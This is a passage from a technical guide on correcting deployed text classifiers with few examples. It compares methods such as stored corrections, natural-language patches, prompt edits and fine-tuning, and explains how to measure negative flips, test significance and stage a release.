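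GRACE's corrections fixed few errors on other documents. At 55% accuracy, an uncorrected model would misclassify about 419 of the 931 documents. With GRACE, the model made 381 errors as it worked through them, so earlier corrections prevented at most about 40 more errors than they caused. The table's last column covers only documents that GRACE had already corrected, so it measures how well GRACE retains corrections rather than debugging accuracy.

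The add-on made a question-answering model 1.32 times slower. A maintainer can see which stored correction produced an answer and delete that correction if it does harm. This is impossible once fine-tuning has spread a correction over 110 million weights.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system that classifies every post by comparing it with stored cases. It sorts social-media posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk. A trained model first summarises each post in a fixed format and keeps the riskiest phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, and each case that is similar enough to the post counts as a vote for its own label.

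Each case has its own similarity threshold, which the team sets by checking how many violations it would catch and how many safe posts it would wrongly flag. A case whose risk is only implicit gets a stricter threshold. If a post doesn't meet any case's threshold, it goes to a human reviewer. Lu and colleagues also recommend keeping the number of cases per label balanced, because common labels otherwise win the vote simply by having more cases, much as the original examples did in Pasunuru and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test.

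Lu and colleagues correct CaseLaw by relabeling cases. After a policy change that affected a fifth of the posts, CaseLaw's average precision was 82.9% and its average recall 82.8%, each about a point or two lower than before. A fine-tuned model fell from about 77% on both measures to about 65%. The comparison may be unfair, since they don't make clear whether they retrained that model under the new policy, and one would expect a drop of this size if they hadn't. The correction was also large. If the library's labels changed in the same proportion as the whole dataset's, about 8,000 cases got new labels.

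### Corrections in words

A single sentence can describe a phenomenon that ten examples only hint at. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022), a correction is a rule such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good." It has a condition $c$ and a consequence $q$. A gate estimates the probability $g(x,c)$ that the condition holds for the input, and an *interpreter* $I(x,q)$ predicts the label from the input and the consequence together. The system then mixes the interpreter's prediction with the old one:

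$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\,I(x,q) + \bigl[1-g(x,c)\bigr]\,f(x)$$

Suppose the old model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.1 probability of being positive. If the gate is 0.9 and the interpreter's probability is 0.95, the result is $0.9\times0.95 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.865$, and the prediction changes to positive. If there are several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest gate value. Some patches give the label directly, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", and need no interpreter.

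The original model can't use such rules without further training. Murty and colleagues trained the gate and the interpreter on sentences and patches made from templates. They replaced many of the adjectives with invented words such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model could find the right answer only by reading the patch. This training happens once, before release, and new patches require no further training. However, it also alters the model, and on one test it lowered F1 from 65.5 to 61.4 before anyone had added a patch.

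The usual alternative is a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against the text. For example, a rule might replace every "bomb" with "good". Murty and colleagues compared both approaches and also tried inserting the patch into the ordinary model's input. The base model was T5-large. The patches came from reading 10 to 20 errors per test set, which is about as much evidence as a set of debugging examples provides.

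| Test set | No correction | Regular expressions | Patch inserted into the input | Language patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mention stars | 93.1% | 92.7% | 90.8% | 94.5% |
| Reviews with slang such as "bomb" or "dope" | 89.1% | 91.9% | 85.2% | 93.2% |
| The same words in their ordinary sense | 100% | 88.1% | 70.1% | 100% |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| Whether two people are married (F1) | 65.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

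Regular expressions achieved about two-thirds of the patches' gain on slang, and they are quick to write and run. But they match words without regard to meaning. On the control test (third row), they caused errors on sentences such as "The bomb was found by the police at the restaurant". A rule about one-star reviews also matched "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent". Regular expressions work well when a fixed string reliably identifies the problem, such as a product name that the classifier mistakes for an insult. They can't easily express a condition like "the customer complains about the ambience".

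Murty and colleagues also found that fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match one to seven patches on the star reviews and the marriage task, but only 16 on slang. Fine-tuning probably did well on slang by teaching the model that "bomb" is a good word, because accuracy on the control test, which used the same words in their ordinary senses, fell sharply and varied widely between runs as the number of training examples grew. The fine-tuning runs used 64 training steps at one learning rate and no original examples, so the methods described earlier for protecting old predictions might have narrowed the gap with patching.

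Patches have their own side effects. Six of the seven patches for the marriage task lowered F1 when Murty and colleagues used each one alone, one of them from 65.5 to 49.4. The gate gave high values even to patches that didn't apply. With all seven present, the most suitable patch usually had the highest value and was chosen over the wrong ones. But when the patches changed a prediction, the chosen patch's condition was true only 42.9% of the time. A team that adds its first patch should therefore test it on ordinary inputs as carefully as it would a fine-tuned model.

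The system also can't combine two patches, and it is unlikely to follow a kind of rule that its training templates didn't cover, such as one that requires counting.

### Editing the prompt of a large language model

Inserting the patch into T5's input mostly made the model worse, and in informal trials GPT-3 also had trouble with such rules. Later language models follow instructions much better. A team that uses one as its classifier can add a rule, some labelled examples or a revised definition to the prompt, and the correction takes effect with the next request.

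In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) compared fine-tuning with Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a question with fixed answers, then returns a probability for each answer. They replaced each study's own model with Jev in 24 published studies. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. On the 38 test sets where the published method had learned from the study's own labels, Jev matched it on only 4.

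The most common cause, behind 18 of the 34 shortfalls, was a labelling convention that the label's name doesn't convey. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups, including posts that don't call for violence. Jev applied the label in its literal sense to 85 posts, while annotators had applied it to 150.

These errors seem well suited to a correction in words, because one sentence can state such a convention. Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences about conventions to the prompts, and scores rose by an average of 2.5 points. That gain is small compared with the 14.4 points from a full automatic search for better questions. They also cite research that found Jev sometimes follows an answer's name instead of its definition. If so, renaming the label may work better than explaining it.

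They then gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set of several hundred, on 11 test sets where Jev had fallen short. This made 13 comparisons, because one set of essays has three scores. In the automatic search, a language model rewrote the questions after being shown errors, and a small statistical model combined Jev's answers. The table shows how much of the gap between the prompt alone and the published method each approach closed.

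| Method | Median share of the gap closed | Cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized questions | 72% | $1.66 and 11 minutes |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa or DeBERTa | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| LoRA on a language model with 27 billion parameters | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

In late 2026, fine-tuning a large model was still the most accurate way to use a few hundred labels. Fine-tuning a BERT-sized classifier was about as accurate as rewriting questions for a larger model.

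Prompt edits can break other predictions too. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models and tracked each test item separately. One task was to decide whether evidence counts as hearsay under US law. GPT-5 worked from 50 labelled examples, and each run cost $0.22 to $0.37. On 49 new examples, the revised prompt for GPT-4o-mini fixed 8 answers and broke 9. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it fixed 7 and broke 6. Accuracy had risen by 12 and 20 points on the validation examples that guided the revisions, so a team that checked only those would have judged both edits successful.

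Some of these changes may be random, since language models can give different answers to the same input. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev identical requests, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed. At that rate, chance would explain only one or two of the 13 to 17 changes on the hearsay task, though the models are different. An instruction applies to every input, just as a change to shared weights does, and the model has to work out when the instruction is relevant.

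Mitra and Mahmud also tried a remedy similar to training on in-danger examples. After each revision, they told GPT-5 which examples it had fixed and which it had broken. Among the 25 examples GPT-5 was working from, the number of answers that changed per round fell from 5.2 to 3.1. However, accuracy on new examples fell by more than five points whether or not GPT-5 received this information.

Some moderation systems put the rules in a separate policy document. *CoPE* (2025) trains a small language model on contradictory examples so that it interprets whatever policy it receives instead of memorizing one. Murty and colleagues used invented words for much the same purpose. Moderators can change the standard by editing the policy, and the model runs on a single graphics processor. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a hate-speech classifier that looks up the relevant passages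 of a policy for each post and returns them with its decision, so a reviewer can see which rule to rewrite. Both systems are well suited to changes in the rules, but less so to errors like the plane sentence, where the rule was clear and the model misread the text.

### The price of each prediction

A fine-tuned correction costs nothing extra once it is in place, whereas a longer prompt adds to the cost of every request. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, measured this at January 2026 prices. On SST-2, the sentiment dataset that Malon and colleagues used, the results were as follows:

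| Model | F1 | Cost per million requests | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 94.4 | $8 | 147 ms |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 87.0 | $192 | 377 ms |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 90.5 | $387 | 326 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructions only | 91.8 | $327 | 1,394 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with examples | 94.4 | $600 | 1,109 ms |

Adding examples roughly doubled the prompt and nearly doubled the cost. The examples helped both models on this task, but on a news-topic task they raised GPT-4o's F1 by 1.7 points and lowered Claude's by 0.8. For the imaginary classifier with 100,000 inputs a day, the examples in Claude's prompt would cost about $27 a day. Newer services can be much cheaper. Jev's median cost in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests was $0.05 per 1,000 inputs, though on different texts.

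A gate could reduce the expense by sending the language model only inputs that seem to belong to the phenomenon, as SERAC does with its second model. If the phenomenon makes up 1% of the traffic and the gate is perfect, Claude with examples would add about $6 per million inputs to BERT's $8, plus the cost of running the gate. If the gate also sent 5% of the other inputs by mistake, Claude would add about $36 instead, and each of those inputs would take roughly a second longer to classify, even though BERT had probably already classified it correctly.

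## Checking the corrected model before release

A fix that corrects every debugging example may still be unsafe to release. To find out, the maintainers need examples that played no part in training. They can run six checks in this order and stop at the first clear failure:

| Check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Held-out examples of the phenomenon | The model has memorized the debugging examples |
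| 2. Reworded and naturally occurring examples | The model has learned a template or a phrase |
| 3. Near misses, whose label should not change | The correction is too broad |
| 4. The original test set | Overall accuracy has dropped |
| 5. Negative flips on the original test set | New errors offset by new correct answers |
| 6. Important subgroups | Damage to one topic, group of users or kind of sentence |

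For check 2, the team can reword held-out examples by hand, but inputs that real users wrote are a harder test. Error reports that arrive while the team works on the fix are a convenient source of these. For check 3, the sentences about literal bombs in Murty and colleagues' slang experiment are good examples to follow.

### Negative flips

Accuracy can stay level while many individual predictions break. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called a prediction that goes from right to wrong a *negative flip*, and measured the negative flip rate (NFR) over all $N$ test inputs:

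$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \text{ and } \hat y_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\bigr]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is a model's prediction and $y_i$ the correct label. (Some papers divide by the number of inputs the old model got right, which gives a higher figure.)

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, brought the measure to text. In one test, they compared BERT classifiers that differed only in their random seed, on a small set of sentence pairs named MRPC. Accuracy was 86.03% both times, and the NFR was 4.17%. On 408 test pairs, those percentages correspond to these counts:

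| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 334 | 17 |
| **Old model wrong** | 17 | 40 |

Each model gets 351 pairs right, but the corrected model gets 17 wrong that the original got right. Users tend to notice such errors. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) points out that a voice assistant seems to have got worse when it suddenly misunderstands a familiar request, while users notice better overall accuracy only over time.

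Retraining with a new seed had similar effects on the three tasks that Malon and colleagues used. Accuracy changed by less than half a point on each, but the negative flip rate (NFR) was 3.56% for inference, 2.32% for duplicate questions and 1.95% for sentiment. Full retraining therefore probably breaks a few percent of predictions even when original accuracy hardly changes. Malon and colleagues don't report flips for their quick fixes, which start from the deployed model, so it is unclear whether those broke fewer.

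A more accurate model can also get examples wrong that the old model got right. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with its larger version, accuracy at detecting duplicate questions rose by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of all predictions changed from right to wrong (the negative flip rate, or NFR). *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer language model. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on 2,000 exam questions. It was reliably better on 11.0% of them but reliably worse on 10.3%.

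Cacioli asked each question ten times to separate real changes from random variation. A quarter of the changes seen in a single run of each model turned out to be noise. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran an unchanged model with the same command, and 1.3% of its scores changed. A team that classifies text by prompting a language model should therefore run the old version twice to see how many answers change without any fix.

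Negative flips can also concentrate in one subgroup. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics. Xie and colleagues found a more extreme case in a CheckList suite that swaps adjectives for synonyms. The old BERT model made no errors on it, while larger BERT models trained with five different seeds failed 77% of the examples on average. The models tended to pass or fail nearly all the examples in a suite, so a team should rerun every suite the old model passed, not just the one for the phenomenon being corrected.

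### Reducing negative flips

Researchers have tried three main remedies. *Distillation* trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, much as Malon and colleagues' KL penalty does. An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several models. *Weight averaging* mixes the parameters of the old and new models:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

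The table gives the NFR with each remedy:

| Update | No remedy | Distillation | Ensemble | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan: image classifier, new random start | 6.44% | 2.35% | 1.70% | – |
| Xie: BERT, new seed, seven tasks | 4.31% | 2.99% | 1.90% | – |
| Xie: BERT to larger BERT, seven tasks | 4.57% | 2.91% | 3.63% | – |
| Schumann: more data, assistant requests | 3.3% | 1.5% | – | 1.4% |
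| Schumann: more data, banking questions | 3.0% | 1.5% | – | 0.8% |
| Schumann: more data, news topics | 3.4% | 1.7% | – | 1.5% |

Plain distillation also passes the old model's mistakes to the new one. Yan and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to examples that the old model had classified correctly. Xie and colleagues applied the distillation penalty only to training examples that the new model was currently breaking. This is close to the KL penalty on in-danger examples suggested earlier, though they used it in full training runs. It didn't help everywhere, and with a new seed it raised the NFR on the inference task from 3.56% to 4.32%.

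Ensembles multiply the computation needed for every prediction, and in Yan and colleagues' test the old model had to be an ensemble too. *ELODI* (2022) aims for the same benefit while running only one model.

Weight averaging adds no computation at prediction time, and the team can adjust $\alpha$ after training. It requires the new model to have started from the old one's weights. When Schumann and colleagues retrained from the pretrained model instead, the averaged models were inaccurate. The method therefore suits a quick fix better than a full retraining. However, Schumann and colleagues added hundreds of examples rather than ten. Intensive fine-tuning stops when the debugging examples are just barely right, so moving partway back to the old weights could undo the correction. A team that tries this should measure debugging accuracy at each value of $\alpha$.

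*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains an extra adapter for updated language models. The adapter learns to imitate the old model on examples the adapter gets wrong, and the new model on the rest. This cut negative flips by up to 40%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve the old model's margins, the gaps between its score for the correct label and its other scores.

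### Which differences are larger than chance

A test set is a sample, so a different sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $N$ examples, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that. For inference, the test set is MNLI's validation set, with 9,815 pairs by the count in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. Malon and colleagues don't name the sets for the other two tasks. They probably used the validation sets there too, since the test labels aren't public, as *DiLM* (2024) notes. Those have 872 sentences for sentiment and 40,430 question pairs, by the counts in *Improving Prompt Tuning with Learned Prompting Layers* (2023).

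If two models took separate tests of equal size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times that of one accuracy. But two versions of a classifier take the same test and agree on most of it, and examples on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. Kübler and colleagues show that, when neither version is truly better, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{share of examples whose score changed}}{N}}$$

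This share counts both negative flips and newly correct answers. Malon and colleagues don't report it, so the last column below uses shares derived from Xie and colleagues' change of seed (6.9% for inference and 4.4% for each of the other tasks). All figures except the test sizes are percentage points.

| Task | Test examples | Margin of error for one accuracy | Smallest significant difference, separate tests | Smallest significant difference, same test (estimate) |
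|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 872 | ±1.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Inference | 9,815 | ±0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Duplicates | 40,430 | ±0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

By this measure, the main result of the 2022 comparison holds for inference. Training on the debugging examples alone or with the KL penalty caused losses of at least 1.1 points, too large for chance to explain even with separate tests. The in-danger method beat the KL penalty by 0.8 to 1.6 points, above the estimated 0.5 on every suite. Most of its changes from the old model were too small to distinguish from zero.

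On duplicate questions, the in-danger method also beat the KL penalty by more than chance would explain on all five suites, but it clearly beat using the debugging examples alone on only two.

The sentiment test set is too small for most of the comparisons. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that even SST-2's larger test set of 1,821 sentences could reliably reveal only differences of about a point or more between top models. Among the quick fixes, the only change from the old model that exceeds this estimate is the in-danger method's four-point loss on the suite about the writer's opinion. The method's win on "used to, but now", one of its 11 wins in original accuracy, is a difference of about three sentences.

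### McNemar's test

With the predictions themselves, a team doesn't need to borrow a flip rate. Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test, from 1947, as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same examples. If the fix broke $b$ predictions and corrected $c$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If neither version is better, each changed prediction is equally likely to be a break or a correction, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When fewer than 25 predictions changed, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact version of the test based on coin-flip probabilities. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one. Nine coin flips would split eight to one or more unevenly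 about 4% of the time.

The in-danger fix for the "if" suite shows why the counts of corrected and broken pairs matter. After the fix, the classifier was right on about 29 more ordinary pairs. The same before-and-after accuracies could have come from correcting 179 pairs and breaking 150, or from correcting 39 and breaking 10. The statistic would be 2.6 in the first case, which could easily be chance, and 17 in the second, which is strong evidence of a real gain.

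Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of the test, because a team checking a release mainly needs to detect harm. On about 20,000 examples, it detected a loss of 0.3 points. They also warn against treating a high flip rate as proof of lost accuracy. Two compressed versions of one model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of scores, but only the second was measurably less accurate. Even when accuracy hasn't dropped, a team may still want to limit negative flips for the sake of its users.

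The flip rate also determines how large the test set must be. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for small differences, comes to roughly

$$N \approx \frac{7.84 \times \text{share of examples whose score changed}}{(\text{difference to detect})^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gentle fix that changes 1% of scores needs about 3,100 examples to reveal a half-point loss. A retraining that changes 6.9% needs about 21,600.

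### Repeating the fix with different examples

A different ten debugging examples might produce a quite different model, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Most of the 2022 results appear to rest on a single draw of examples, and a score of 100% from one draw is weak evidence that a method will work on the next ten reports.

Repeating a quick fix costs little:

1. Set aside the held-out examples once, and use them for every draw.
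2. Draw ten debugging examples at random from the rest.
3. Make the whole fix again from the deployed model, with a new random seed and a new search for in-danger examples.
4. Repeat this about eight times, and record the average, the spread and the worst result.

Malon and colleagues measured 25 seconds for an in-danger fix, so eight take under four minutes. If the team has only 20 examples to draw from, two draws of ten will share five examples on average, so the spread in the results will understate how much they would vary with fresh reports.

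Releasing whichever fix scores best on the held-out examples means choosing partly by luck. Xie and colleagues instead trained 20 models and picked the one with the fewest negative flips, on average, relative to the others. On test data not used for the choice, its negative flip rate relative to the old models was 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for a typical single model.

### A worked decision

The imaginary classifier from earlier handles 100,000 inputs a day and misclassifies all of the 1% that belong to the phenomenon. Suppose the team has 60 checked examples of the phenomenon. It holds out 40 and draws its debugging examples from the other 20. It also has two sets of 10,000 ordinary labelled inputs and keeps one set in reserve.

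The team sets its thresholds before training, so that a promising result can't tempt it to relax them. A fix that gets 80% of the phenomenon right breaks even at a loss of about 0.8 points on ordinary inputs. To leave a margin, the team requires the entire 95% interval for the change in original accuracy to lie above −0.5 points. The interval is

$$\frac{c-b}{N} \pm \frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

If the only requirement is no statistically significant drop in accuracy, a worse model is more likely to pass on a small test set, where real losses are harder to detect. With 872 test sentences, a model that had lost a full percentage point of accuracy would usually pass.

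| Check | Threshold | First fix | Revised fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | At least 32 of 40 right, and at least 28 in every draw | 37, worst draw 31 | 35, worst draw 30 |
| Reworded and natural examples | At least 15 of 20 right | 17 | 16 |
| Near misses | At most 2 of 50 newly wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Change in original accuracy | Interval above −0.5 points | −0.40 to 0.00 | −0.21 to +0.13 |
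| Negative flips | At most 1% | 0.60% | 0.38% |
| Worst of ten subgroups | No significant drop | 18 broken, 2 corrected | 4 broken, 2 corrected |

The first fix made 60 correct predictions on ordinary inputs wrong and corrected 40 others. McNemar's statistic is 4.0, so the net loss is statistically significant, but small enough to accept. The subgroup check still rules out the fix, because 18 of the 60 new errors are on complaints about billing.

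With ten subgroups, one may look bad by chance. Kübler and colleagues' *max drop* test accounts for this. It computes $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ for each subgroup and compares the largest value with the largest across all ten subgroups in simulated coin flips. The value for billing complaints is 3.6, which would occur by chance at most about 0.2% of the time. The fix would still have gained about 925 correct answers a day and lost about 200, but the team had decided in advance not to accept such a drop in any one subgroup.

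The team rejects the first fix and searches the training set for billing complaints that the fix causes the model to misclassify. It adds some of these to the in-danger examples and trains again. It can't use the 18 complaints from the test set, because the model could then pass by memorizing them. The team uses the reserve set to measure how the revised fix affects ordinary inputs, since results on the other set influenced the revision.

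The revised fix passes. It got 35 of 40 answers right, which is consistent with a true debugging accuracy of about 74% to 95%. Even at 74% and with the largest loss in the interval, the fix would gain about 740 correct answers a day and lose about 210, so the team can release it.

### Staged release and rollback

The test sets may not resemble current traffic, so the team should start by running both models on live inputs while users still get the old model's answers. Reviewers need to label only the inputs on which the models disagree. If the classifier has two labels and the test results hold, the models will disagree on about 1,590 inputs a day, and the new model will be wrong on about 24% of those, or about 47 in a random sample of 200. The team might decide beforehand to stop if it finds 80 or more errors by the new model in the sample, which would mean that live inputs differ substantially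 from the tests.

The new model can then serve 5% of users, 25%, and finally everyone, with a fixed waiting period at each stage. Assigning each user, rather than each input, to one model prevents the same person from getting inconsistent answers. The small first stage can reveal problems that labelled examples can't, such as slower responses or another program that depends on the old model's scores.

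The team should keep the old model ready to run, along with its preprocessing and decision thresholds, so that they can roll back to it. They should also decide in advance who may do so and on what evidence. A BERT-sized model takes up less than half a gigabyte, so storage is no obstacle. A rollback also restores the original errors, so the team may need people to review inputs like the misclassified ones until the next fix.

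Sheng and Lu propose a partial alternative, as a proof of concept for language models, that keeps the new model but sends the inputs most at risk of a negative flip back to the old one. This could easily undo a few-example fix. The two models should disagree most on the kind of input the fix targets, so a rule that treats disagreement as a sign of risk would send those inputs back to the model that gets them wrong.

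## Correcting the same model again and again

A classifier that stays in use will need more than one correction, and some problems appear only after several. A later fix can undo an earlier one, and losses of original accuracy that are individually too small to notice can add up. Users also report errors in the version they are using, so each fix affects which errors the team must correct next.

### One hundred updates in a row

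Lin and colleagues, whose replay experiments are described earlier, ran the most detailed study of such a series. Their model, BART-base, answers a question from an accompanying passage. They trained it on the SQuAD dataset, then gave it 100 batches of 64 new questions, which they call episodes. The first episode contained only SQuAD questions. Their share fell by a tenth of its previous value each time, to under 40% by the tenth episode and to zero after about 40 episodes. Questions from other datasets replaced them. Most of these came from one dataset at a time, with a 50% chance of switching to another at each episode.

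In episode $t$, the latest model $f_{t-1}$ answers the questions $Q_t$, and annotators supply the correct answers only where it was wrong:

$$E_t = \{(x,y)\in Q_t \mid f_{t-1}(x)\neq y\}$$

The method under test trains on $E_t$ and produces $f_t$. Two methods that start from the same model therefore soon have different errors to learn from. Lin and colleagues measured five things:

- *errors fixed*: the share of $E_t$ that $f_t$ gets right immediately after the update;
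- *original data*: accuracy on SQuAD questions;
- *earlier questions*: accuracy on everything in the stream so far, $Q_1$ to $Q_{t-1}$;
- *first attempts*: the share of questions in the stream that the model got right before anyone corrected it;
- *unseen questions*: accuracy on held-out questions from the same sources as the stream.

The overall score is the average of the last four. Every method fixed more than 95% of the errors at once, so the methods barely differ on this measure. The other results after the last episode are below, in percent. Numbers in brackets are the sizes of the candidate pool from which a method picked examples to replay.

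| Method | Original data | Earlier questions | First attempts | Unseen questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 80.3 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 31.3 | 45.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.2 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| $L^2$ penalty | 71.1 | 83.6 | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 68.6 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 53.3 | 65.3 |
| Random replay | 78.1 | 86.5 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
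| MaxLoss (256) | 77.5 | 89.3 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 68.3 |
| MaxLoss (1,024) | 80.7 | 91.0 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 69.6 |
| Maximally interfered retrieval (256) | 79.5 | 90.4 | 55.9 | 51.3 | 69.3 |
| Maximally interfered retrieval (1,024) | 78.1 | 87.9 | 55.7 | 50.7 | 68.1 |
| Maximally interfered retrieval (256) with $L^2$ penalty | 79.5 | 90.0 | 57.5 | 52.7 | 69.9 |
| Offline refinement | 83.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.2 | 81.9 |

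With plain fine-tuning, the model lost 14 points on the original data over 100 updates, an average of 0.14 points per update. Detecting a loss that small would take about 40,000 test examples by the sample-size formula given earlier, even if the update changed only 1% of the scores. A team that compared each version only with the previous one could approve all 100 updates without noticing the decline.

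The $L^2$ penalty has a similar weakness. It discourages large changes from the previous version of the model, but 100 small changes can still add up to a large one. With either parameter penalty, accuracy on the original data was lower at the end of the stream than its average over the stream. Replay in every episode mostly prevented this decline. The replay methods in the table mixed 32 stored examples into each update, drawn from a memory of original training data and a memory of past errors. When the selective methods replayed examples only every third episode, they ended two to four points lower on the original data.

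Replay mattered more than the rule for choosing the examples. Random replay kept 78.1% on the original data, within the range of the selective methods (77.5% to 80.7%), though most of those did better on earlier questions. Lin and colleagues also tried four other kinds of stream, varying how often the main source switched or how mixed the questions were. Random replay had the best overall score in two, and MaxLoss in the other two.

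Offline refinement gathers all the errors of the original model and trains on them together, along with some original data. Its 12-point lead over the best online method is misleading because "first attempts" counts answers the online methods gave before any correction, while offline refinement answered the questions after training on the errors among them. Without that measure, it averages 77.9, against 74.1 for the best online method. Offline refinement still did better on all three remaining measures, but users would have had the uncorrected model, with its 35.4% success rate, the whole time the errors were being collected.

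These figures don't apply directly to a classifier. BART-base writes out its answer instead of choosing from a short list of labels, so it can't drift towards one label. Its updates also involved much more training than a ten-example fix. Plain fine-tuning made 20 passes over about 30 errors per episode, or about 80 gradient steps, whereas intensive fine-tuning takes at most three.

### The size of the candidate pool

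As the table shows, a larger candidate pool improved the overall score of MaxLoss, which ranks examples by their loss after a trial update, but not that of maximally interfered retrieval, which ranks them by how much their loss rises. Lin and colleagues conclude that the rise in loss is a less stable basis for ranking than the loss itself. Both methods always replay 32 examples, so with the larger pool they replay the top thirty-second of the candidates instead of the top eighth. Perhaps the examples with the largest rises are unusual ones that the trial update happened to disturb, and replaying them does little for the rest.

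The finding may not need an explanation, though, because it rests on scores after the last episode. Averaged over the whole stream, MaxLoss scored 68.1 with 256 candidates, 66.5 with 512 and 68.2 with 1,024, which shows no trend. The final scores may also come from single runs. The appendix describes 40 runs per method, but the online methods' final accuracies on original data and earlier questions are all multiples of 1/512, which would almost never happen with averages of 40 runs. This evidence is too weak to guide a maintainer's choice of pool size.

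### Fixes that undo earlier fixes

In *Transformer-Patcher*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on classifiers. They had a BERT classifier judge 10,496 factual claims one by one and corrected each mistake as it occurred. Without corrections, the classifier would have made 1,231 mistakes. They compared three ways of correcting it: fine-tuning with a KL penalty, a gated store of corrections modelled on SERAC, and their own method, which adds one neuron per mistake.

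| Method | Corrections needed | Corrected claims still right at the end | Test accuracy (76.9% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 1,250 | 16% | 77.1% |
| Gated store | 1,588 | 100% | 54.5% |
| Added neurons | 998 | 100% | 76.9% |

With the KL penalty, the classifier lost 84% of its corrections while its accuracy on the original test data stayed level, so a team that tracked only that accuracy would have missed the loss. The corrections didn't prevent later mistakes either, since the classifier needed slightly more corrections than the number of errors it would have made if left unchanged.

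The penalty may be part of the reason the model loses earlier corrections. In shorter runs of about 63 corrections each, plain fine-tuning kept 83% of them, while fine-tuning with the penalty kept only 49%. The penalty protected accuracy on the training data, which fell from 94.1% to 93.9% with it and to 91.1% without it. But it holds the model to its earlier predictions on a random sample made up almost entirely of original examples, so past corrections have no comparable protection. These corrections are also fragile because training stopped as soon as the label was right, as in intensive fine-tuning.

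Replaying only past corrections can make a model worse at its original task. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this with a T5 question-answering model that received 1,000 corrections. Plain fine-tuning left it with an F1 of 0.82 on the corrected questions and lowered its F1 on the original task from 0.72 to 0.56. When they also retrained it periodically on all the earlier corrections, its F1 rose to 0.99 on the corrected questions but fell to 0.27 on the original task. The same retraining improved their court-document classifier on both the corrections and the original task, so the harm isn't inevitable, but the risk is a good reason to replay original examples and past corrections together, as Lin and colleagues did.

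The neurons that Huang and colleagues add sit in the last feed-forward layer of the network, and all the original weights stay frozen. For a vector $q$ entering that layer, the output with one added neuron is

$$\text{FFN}_p(q) = \text{FFN}(q) + a_p\,v_p, \qquad a_p = \text{Act}(q\cdot k_p + b_p)$$

Training sets $k_p$ and $b_p$ so that the activation $a_p$ is large for the misclassified claim and close to zero for a stored set of other inputs. The vector $v_p$ then changes the label. After 998 corrections, the classifier was only 1.4% larger. Huang and colleagues still suggest periodically fine-tuning the original model on all the accumulated mistakes and then removing the added neurons.

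The number of corrections in the table also shows how much the later errors depend on the method. The gated store needed 357 more corrections than the untouched model made mistakes, presumably because stored corrections spread to claims they didn't fit. Hartvigsen and colleagues saw an even wider range on their court documents, from 381 corrections with GRACE to 780 with another method.

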